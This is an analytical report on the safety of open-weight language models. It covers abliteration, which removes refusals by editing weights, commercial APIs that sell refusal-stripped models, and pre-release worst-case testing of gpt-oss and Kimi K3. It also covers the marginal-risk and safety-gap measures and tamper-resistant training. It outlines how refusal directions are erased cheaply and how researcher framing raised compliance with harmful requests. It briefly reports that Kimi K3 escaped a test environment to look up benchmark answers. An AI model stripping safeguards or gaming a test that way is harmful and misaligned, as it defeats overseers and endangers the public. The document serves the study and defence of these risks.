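The notice gives no reason for the closure, so it is not evidence that OpenAI considered fine-tuning too dangerous. Low demand or the cost of running the service could also explain it. Still, the closure removes a way of weakening the safety training of OpenAI's models. Meta could not have stopped people from fine-tuning Llama 2 once it had published the weights.

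Other suppliers may still offer the service, but Stanford HAI's list of them is almost three years old and a poor guide to what a startup can buy today. Startups can still fine-tune open-weight models. A company that switches to one because of OpenAI's decision can use every precaution described here, including those that need the weights. But if it runs the model itself, no supplier will screen its data or monitor its product.

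## Abliteration: selling open models with refusals removed

Abliteration deliberately suppresses a model's refusals by editing its weights directly instead of training it on new examples. The word combines "ablation" and "obliteration". Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, even when that isn't the goal. Volunteers have published thousands of abliterated models, and in 2026 a California startup began renting out a very capable one.

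### One direction for refusal

As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers had found that some directions in this space correspond to ideas, such as humour or the language of the text. The further the arrow extends in one of these directions, the more strongly that idea is present.

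In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found one direction that separated the two. Erasing this direction from the model's activity mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

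Changing the weights makes the suppression of refusals permanent. For a model with 70 billion weights, this cost less than $5 in computing and, unlike fine-tuning, required no examples of harmful answers.

Removing refusals changed most other abilities little. The edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 79.9% before, and lost 0.4 points on school mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell more, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test's questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models often refuse to discuss.

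The edit was less effective on some models. On HarmBench, the edited Qwen models answered about 80% of the harmful requests. The edited Llama-2 70B answered only 4.4% when given its standard safety instructions, but 62.9% without them. These instructions offer little protection in practice, because whoever runs the weights can leave them out.

Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof and did not claim to know what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

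### Why refusal is more complicated than that

Later research supports this caution. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, summarises two of the results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that recognising harm and refusing are separate, so a model may answer a request that it still represents as harmful.

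*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and needlessly refusing harmless ones. The different kinds probably share a core mechanism, with additions specific to each. Someone may therefore be able to suppress most refusals without fully understanding how refusal works.

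*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that some newer models were harder to strip of refusals than older ones and others were easier, and that the result could change with the method. The study compared five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release, mostly from the same family. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused after editing. With methods that target refusal directions, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older one's to 37 points above it. With a different kind of edit, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above.

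Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published. Four of them refused less than the best version Young had made of the same model. One refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's, and its average ability score was within a point of the original model's. A developer who tries to remove refusals from its own model on a fixed budget before publishing the weights may therefore overestimate how well the model will resist other people's attempts.

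### A different decision-maker

Sellers of abliterated models often say that abliteration removes only the refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this claim with a task unrelated to harmful requests. A model from Google's Gemma family, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and an abliterated copy of each received the same instructions and the same analysts' notes on 60 Warsaw shares. Each week, they bet on whether a share would rise or fall. The four models made 21,600 bets, and the originals never refused.

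The edited Gemma bet on rising share prices 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. But the edited Gemma reported slightly less confidence than before and the edited Qwen reported more, so the editing did not simply make the models bolder. None of the models had any skill at picking shares.

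This result covers one task in one market, with models edited by one publisher. It is still good evidence against the claim that abliteration changes only refusals, because any difference on a task without refusals must be a side effect. A startup that used such a model to screen loan applications or forecast sales could get more optimistic answers than it expected, and testing the model for refusals would not reveal the problem.

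Fafuła also found, by accident, that the edited Gemma came with an outdated file for formatting conversations, which garbled the instructions the model received. Few startups would check a download closely enough to notice this. Fafuła discarded the results and reran the test with the right file.

### Thousands of modified copies

In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The number has grown partly because abliteration no longer requires an expert. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said it used to take a senior data scientist, but now anyone with a $400 laptop can do it. Free software automates the process and can finish in minutes.

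Arditi and colleagues expected their method to make removing refusals only slightly easier, since fine-tuning could already do it. The tenfold rise suggests that convenience mattered more than they thought, although others were studying refusal in similar ways and might have found the method anyway.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) is older but provides the most systematic count, covering 8,608 repositories of open-weight models with modified safeguards. That number includes models changed by fine-tuning and other methods, so it does not conflict with the 6,000. Neither number measures how many people use the models, and both count some models more than once because volunteers often republish the same one in a smaller format. More than half of the models in the 2025 study came in a format designed for ordinary home computers.

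Sokhansanj tested 20 representative modified models with unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation, instructions for crimes and ways to evade regulations. The modified models complied with 80.0% of requests on average, and unmodified models with 19.2%. Size made no consistent difference, and some modified models with 14 billion weights complied at least as often as others with 70 billion.

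Unmodified models complied with nearly one in five unsafe requests, and modification raised that rate roughly fourfold. A startup therefore cannot assume that an ordinary open-weight model will refuse such requests.

The top 5% of publishers accounted for over 60% of downloads, so Hugging Face could affect most downloads by acting against a fairly small number of accounts. It could not remove copies that people already have. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed one popular abliteration tool, is also working to keep the tool available if repositories start removing such models.

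### A startup that rents out a modified model

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting these flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. During that time only selected security partners had access.

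The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Critics objected that these safeguards would be harder to enforce after release. Once people have the weights, only the training remains, and abliteration can undo much of it.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, including abliteration. On three standard tests of refusal, the original scored about 90% and Anthropic's abliterated copy scored 3%, 2% and 12%, according to Wright (2026) in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*. Anthropic found no significant loss of ability in the copy. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200.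 Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, and has an interest in showing that open weights are risky, but a startup had already done the same thing commercially.

Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, launched its modified GLM-5.3 at the end of August, within days of the weights' planned release. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company was founded in 2025 and advertises AI that "doesn't say no". The company says that the edit leaves the original's reasoning, coding and other strengths unchanged. Anthropic's tests make this plausible for the model's abilities, but Fafuła's results are a reason to doubt that everything else stays the same.

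Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) explains that Abliteration runs its edited model itself and sells access through an API for about $5 per million tokens. The company does not publish the edited weights. Its API accepts requests written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so a customer can switch by changing a web address and an API key.

The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, is aimed at people with professional reasons to ask for harmful text, including red teams, who attack a client's systems with permission, and moderators, who need examples of abuse to train a filter. It also mentions machine-learning researchers and defence contractors. Another page, *Policy gateway backend guide (bring your own policy)*, describes a broader market of product teams building assistants, internal tools and agents.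 It advises them to stop selling "uncensored" and instead "Sell controllable behavior". A startup could build an ordinary-looking assistant on a model without refusals, and its users might never learn which model it was.

### What the company blocks and what it leaves to customers

The service produces no images or video. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company presumably enforces these limits on text with a filter, since the edit suppresses refusals in general. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the company was also working on preventing violence but had no robust identity checks.

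Beyond that, customers write their own rules through a layer called the Policy Gateway, which can allow, refuse, rewrite or escalate a request, or remove private information from it. In the company's examples, it lets a security team ask for code that exploits a known flaw, masks a patient's details before they reach the model, and refuses a request for help harassing a colleague.

Such rules can be more precise than a supplier's general refusals. A hospital and a red team need different limits, and each knows its users better than Z.ai does. But the quality of the rules depends on the customer. A sample policy on the company's *Policy Gateway* page lists "Illegal instructions" and "High-risk requests" as forbidden terms. The gateway blocks messages that contain a listed term, so, taken literally, those entries would block only messages containing those exact phrases. The gateway can also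 check for broader categories, such as hate and harassment, which should catch more. A customer may run the rules in a mode that records violations without blocking them, or use the model without the rules.

The arrangement puts a downloaded model back behind a rented API. Like any model host, Abliteration can read requests, refuse them and close accounts.

By default, Abliteration keeps no record of requests and answers, but it can send the gateway's decisions to the customer's own logging system. This arrangement suits a security firm that handles its clients' secrets, and it protects an honest customer from its own badly behaved users. It does much less to protect the public from a dishonest customer, because that customer writes the rules and holds the only lasting record. Abliteration could check who its customers are without keeping any of their text.

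Closing an account would also have limited effect, because someone barred by one host can probably find another. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model from several providers through one API, with automatic switching between them.

### Willingness to answer and real help

A model that agrees to everything may still be of little use to a criminal. In a July 2026 pilot, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from using the internet, tried to measure both how willing models were to comply and how helpful their answers were. It collected nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of which had open weights. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse it had identified. Each request came in three versions, one with an openly harmful purpose, one with no stated purpose and one from a supposed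 researcher.

The 27 models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they warned about the danger but supplied the content. Adding a claim to be a researcher to an otherwise identical request raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Two of the models were publicly available copies from which volunteers had removed the safeguards, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The testers also ran automated web searches for the same information and graded what each model's answer added. About a third of all answers gave meaningful help beyond what the searches found. Most of the models had their original safeguards, so this result is evidence both that ordinary safeguards are weak and that abliteration removes them.

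The result for stripped models is the least surprising in the pilot and is based on the least evidence. If the testers spread the requests evenly, each model gave about 90 answers, and two volunteer-made copies cannot represent thousands. The 89% and 100% figures measure compliance, not how useful the answers were. For models that still refuse, the results are probably a lower limit, because the testers asked each question once, without rephrasing it or following up. Tech Against Terrorism designed and graded the test and also campaigns on the subject, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

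Other experiments show that a model can become much more willing to help with harmful tasks without becoming much better at them. Young cites a study in which suppressing refusals raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study, edited coding models agreed to plant security flaws, but how often they succeeded depended on their size. Sokhansanj's finding that small models comply as readily as large ones is therefore less alarming than it seems, because a small model with its refusals removed may agree to write an attack but produce one that does not work.

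GLM-5.3 is a more serious case because it is also capable. In Anthropic's tests, which Vonk recounts, it built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, built one in 56. On a harder test of taking over open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero. Removing refusals from GLM-5.2 would have made it more likely to attempt these tasks but not able to complete them.

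A model with its refusals removed can also do harm without giving the user any new information. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US counter-terrorism research centre, told Michigan Public that some of these models respond to plans for violence with cheerful encouragement. He worried that a chatbot could lead a lonely person further towards violence. Comparing the model's answers with web search results would miss this harm, which a small model could also cause.

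### Misuse on record

There is little evidence of misuse. Michigan Public found several accounts on X whose owners said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, which may be lawful. Someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted help getting past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended an abliteration tool. These are people's own statements, and nobody has publicly connected them to a completed attack.

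Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant, with more than 70 deaths. But these cases involve at least 11 tools, and the total does not separate models with refusals removed from ordinary chatbots, so it provides little evidence of how much abliteration adds to the threat.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, pointed out that by October 6, 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. His point is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

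Misuse of closed models is also easier to detect. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that over eight months it had caught several people trying to use Claude for weapons work, including on biological weapons. It could catch them because it monitors use of its own models, which no supplier can do with downloaded weights. The public record is therefore bound to contain more misuse of closed models than of models with their refusals removed, regardless of which is actually more common.

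### Arguments over models that do not refuse

Defenders have the clearest need for such models. Devon, one of Abliteration's founders, told TechCrunch that the goal was to let defenders "move as fast as possible". Hunter suggested that law enforcement could also use a modified model to simulate attacks. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during a breach in July after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

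That incident shows that refusals can obstruct a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for removing refusals altogether, since nothing suggests that Hugging Face had abliterated GLM-5.2. Some security firms told TechCrunch that they valued models with refusals removed for advanced red teaming, while others preferred to fine-tune an existing model.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer a safer alternative. Organisations can register to use their most capable models for security work, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. This lets a supplier help a hospital's security team without giving everyone the same help. But registration favours established organisations, and a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may not get approval. Z.ai argued for making its model widely available partly for the sake of such developers. Their objection is reasonable, but suppliers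 should respond by making customer checks quicker and broader rather than by removing them.

Excessive refusals annoy many other users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Abliteration seems to be targeting these customers, but Gizmodo calls removing safeguards altogether a reckless way to solve their problem.

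A narrower edit might be enough. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) describes versions of two Chinese models that answer questions on censored topics but still refuse harmful requests. The company says the change did not reduce the models' knowledge or reasoning. Researchers have found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, which makes such a selective edit credible. But these kinds of refusal also share a common core, so anyone who relies on such a model should test whether its other refusals have weakened too.

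Weidmann objects to refusals on political grounds. He regards a model as a tool like a search engine, and resents that a few companies decide what it may output. If only powerful people have unrestricted models, he told Michigan Public, this "will lock in power structure forever". Some models censor political content, which shows that developers do not always add refusals to protect users. Powerful organisations can also get around refusals more easily than anyone else, since a government can easily afford $1,200.

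The same point also counts against Weidmann, because if capable organisations can already strip a model's refusals, a cheap public service mostly helps people who can't, including inexperienced criminals as well as honest researchers. A search engine also doesn't encourage its user to carry out an attack, as a stripped model might. Weidmann's argument strongly supports making weights public and letting people change them, but it gives less support to selling a stripped model to strangers.

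Critics of Abliteration expect the business to spread. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen called it a "nightmare scenario" that would create a grey market in unrestricted versions of leading models. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to sociopaths and predicted that people would use them to do harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was alarmed that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

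Abliteration's service adds most to what criminals can do when the model is most capable and hardest to run at home. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which at the usual two bytes each fill 640 gigabytes, far more than a laptop can hold in memory. To run a stripped copy themselves, people would have to buy or rent expensive hardware and know how to set it up, while Abliteration's customers need only an account. Abliteration could answer that the weights are public and that anyone can download one of thousands of stripped models, but that answer holds only for small models.

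It would be better for such a person to use a host that checks customers than to run the model privately, where nobody can intervene. Abliteration would have a stronger defence if it checked its customers' identities. Its advertised customers are mostly companies and professionals who could prove who they are, so it would lose little legitimate business.

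## gpt-oss and Kimi K3: testing a model before its weights are released

By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, volunteers had removed the refusals from thousands of open-weight models. Any supplier that publishes weights can expect the same to happen to its model, and a startup may then build a product on the modified version. But before releasing the weights, the supplier can find out how dangerous that version would be.

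Someone who downloads a model's weights can remove its refusals, and the supplier can't recall the copies. The supplier therefore needs to find out before release what the model could do without refusals. An ordinary safety test doesn't show this, because it counts how often the model refuses harmful requests.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss before releasing its weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers assumed a much stronger attacker than a hobbyist with an abliteration tool. This attacker had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and could train a finished model further but could not build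 a comparable one from scratch.

Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The rest aimed to improve its skill in the two subjects.

OpenAI's internal risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" level of danger for each subject. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both subjects, so the team compared gpt-oss with o3. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could make was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High too. They also compared it with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

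The table shows how the specially trained gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Open questions about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
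| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero on the open-ended questions about threats because it refused to answer, but the specially trained version beat the human experts' baseline of 20%. A count of refusals can therefore be misleading about what a model is able to do. At finding errors in protocols, the specially trained version remained below the experts even after extra training aimed at that weakness.

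The training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity performance. The team tested it on puzzles from hacking competitions and five simulated computer networks. The model improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, but by less than the margin of error, and it stayed below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

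An attacker can also try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group searching published software for flaws might be willing to make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably alert the defenders.

The team concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

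### Outside reviewers and the limits of the test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the specially trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. These results are somewhat less reassuring than OpenAI's own, in which o3 was usually ahead. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's comparison. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and the researcher Daniel Kang gave feedback, but the paper doesn't describe their advice.

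The test may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. The team had fairly little specialised training data and gave the model only basic tools. They also did not try to put back the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. OpenAI's result is an estimate for August 2025. The published weights will remain available as attackers' tools and methods keep improving, so a later attacker may be able to do more with the same model.

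Another limitation probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to rival open-weight models. The team compared the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could make with the rivals roughly as published, without giving them the same training. If that training would also have improved the rivals, gpt-oss added less than the measured difference.

OpenAI stood to benefit from a result that let it release the model. But it also had some of the best training methods, which an independent tester might have lacked. It would probably be best for the developer to do the training and for outsiders to choose the tests and check the results.

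The study also covers only two kinds of harm. A model could pass the tests for both and still encourage a suicidal user of a companion app, or discuss sex with a child through a toy. The result therefore doesn't show that gpt-oss is safe for a startup's product.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI gave particular weight to marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing technology. If *B*ₙ is the risk after the *n*th release, the marginal risk of that release is

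*m*ₙ = *B*ₙ − *B*ₙ₋₁.

There is a good argument for judging releases this way. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects nobody and denies honest startups a model that may be cheaper or more private.

The trouble is that the additions accumulate. After *N* releases, the total risk is

*B*_N = *B*₀ + *m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*_N.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 20 on a 100-point test of dangerous ability, and every developer considers an increase of three points acceptable. If each new release adds three points and serious danger begins at 45, the ninth release crosses that line by raising the score from 44 to 47. Its developer can still truthfully say that it added no more than any earlier release did.

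Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. A developer could do this by setting a fixed limit that applies however capable its rivals' models become. OpenAI's comparison with o3 worked roughly this way, because o3 was below the High level.

A developer can also make marginal risk look smaller by counting more existing risk in the baseline. OpenAI included closed models in its baseline, reasoning that attackers can sometimes trick them or split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. This is partly fair, but the supplier of a closed model can fix those weaknesses, whereas an open release permanently adds to the baseline.

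### The safety gap

Three weeks before OpenAI's study, researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, had proposed a standard way to measure how much a model's safeguards are holding back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as

*E* = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on a hazardous subject that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The safety gap is how much *E* increases when someone removes the safeguards.

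The researchers measured this for biology in five Llama 3 models from Meta, with 1 to 405 billion weights. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and hardly changed when the team removed the safeguards. But the original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while those without safeguards answered up to 95%.

At 95% compliance, the smallest model would have an *E* of about 0.52 (0.55 × 0.95) and the largest about 0.81 (0.85 × 0.95). With their safeguards in place, most of the models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. Testing only the original models would therefore have shown almost no difference between a small model and one with far more knowledge of biological weapons. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family showed the same pattern.

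Llama 3.3 70B was an exception because it complied with more of the dangerous requests before anyone changed it. Weak safeguards make the safety gap smaller without making the model safer, so a developer should publish both values of *E*, not just the difference.

The measure is crude in other ways. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would score about 0.25. Most of the multiple-choice questions are harmless, and a model that answers them well may do worse on the dangerous requests. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that *E* could then be too high. They chose this method because they knew of no public test that paired realistic dangerous requests with correct answers, and publishing one would be risky.

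They also found that removing safeguards by fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in bigger models. Removing them by abliteration caused almost no loss, though the team lacked the equipment to try it on the largest model.

Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed chemical and biological risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba reported a brief test of the finished model, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of its R1 model. OpenAI's study appeared within weeks, so at least one major open-weight release has now come with a test with the safeguards removed.

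### Kimi K3

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on its own service on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. In between, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still decide not to release the weights.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the time to test K3's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, compares K3 with GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June, and with the strongest American closed models.

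| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the result applies to small, poorly protected companies. K3 did not run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

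K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. Its safety gap in cybersecurity seems to have been small only because there was little refusal to remove. A startup offering K3 to the public would have to supply its own protection against such requests.

The government assessment was narrower than OpenAI's. It covered hacking but not biology, and K3's hosting arrangements limited the choice of tests. The testers also did not train the model to be more dangerous. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* broadly supports the assessment and reports that K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models the company had tested before.

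Moonshot AI's publicity focused on what K3 could do for customers. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* advertises the model's performance in coding, knowledge work and reasoning, and the model card gives scores on tests of these abilities. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the company released the weights with a technical report. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls the licence restrictive.

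Anzen Research, which audited K3 independently, reports that the model came with the governments' assessment of its abilities but no audit of whether it tended to misbehave. Anzen's own results varied several-fold between two set-ups, and some of the refusals it recorded came from the provider's filters rather than K3. Testing a model through a provider's service can therefore make it look safer than it will be when a startup runs the weights itself. K3 also nearly always recognised that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in a product.

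Some problems became public only after the weights were released. In August, K3 escaped from a restricted test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took a different approach with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. It said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. This is marginal-risk reasoning, and Moonshot gave figures for it from an in-house test of models' ability to attack real software flaws.

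| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far more capable than K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the account frank and unusual for a launch announcement, and notes that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures until the weights were available.

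According to Moonshot, K3.1 Pro added no marginal risk on this test because DeepSeek's model was already better at it. But about three months after K3's weights came out, the best score in the table for a downloadable model was more than two and a half times K3's. Releases like these can look harmless when judged one at a time, even while the total risk rises quickly.

The table also suggests that testing a model after a modest amount of extra training, as OpenAI did, may greatly underestimate what another laboratory or a government could eventually do with the same weights. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. OpenAI's extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but Moonshot's raised K3's score from 33.3% to 90.5%. The models and tests differ, though, and Moonshot probably spent far more than the attacker OpenAI had imagined.

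In Moonshot's comparison of two versions, the one without the cuts gives a rough idea of the ability someone might restore by training K3.1 Pro on the missing material. A full removal test would also have to show how much that training would cost and whether it would take the model beyond 90.5%.

Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. That comparison was reassuring for gpt-oss in 2025 because o3 itself fell short of OpenAI's High level. It is much less reassuring now because OpenAI placed its closed model Astra at the still higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity in September 2026, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. An open-weight model could be well behind Astra and still be dangerous.

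*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published by the British government's AISI on December 8, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so an open-weight model reached that level within about five months, even though its developer had deliberately held back its hacking skills.

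## Deep Ignorance: can safeguards be built into the weights?

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by leaving material on cyberattacks out of its training. The goal of such work is a published model that stays safe even if someone downloads and retrains it. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removing it slow, expensive or difficult. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant to the degree that it survives attempts to train or edit it away.

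Developers have tried four approaches.

| Approach | What the developer does | What an attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the finished model to decline harmful requests | Suppress the refusals, for example by abliteration, which leaves the knowledge intact |
| Tamper-resistant training | Trains the model against simulated attempts to retrain it | Find a form of retraining that the simulations did not cover |
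| Unlearning | Disrupts knowledge the model already has | Revive the knowledge, much of which is usually still there |
| Data filtering | Removes text on the subject before training begins | Teach the model the subject from new material |

### Training against simulated attackers

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard. The training program then makes a copy, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker might, and measures how much hazardous knowledge comes back. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, and repeats this hundreds of times. The program searches for weights θ that minimise

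λ₁ × average L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L₁ is low if the attacked copy is still safe, and L₂ is low if the original is still good at everything else. The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness.

The choice of L₁ was crucial. When the team tried to maximize the attacker's training error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell quickly. Making the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better and held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

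Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it with up to 26 attacks, most of them much longer than the simulated ones. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Hazardous subject | Original model | Best rival method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
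| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR blocked access to most of the hazardous knowledge, but it lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. Few startups would choose such a model over a rival without the defence. TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the protected model still succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary one. The defence also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

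Some kinds of fine-tuning that the simulations had not covered defeated the safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues expected later work to close these gaps easily, but tests in 2026 broke the leading defences of this kind.

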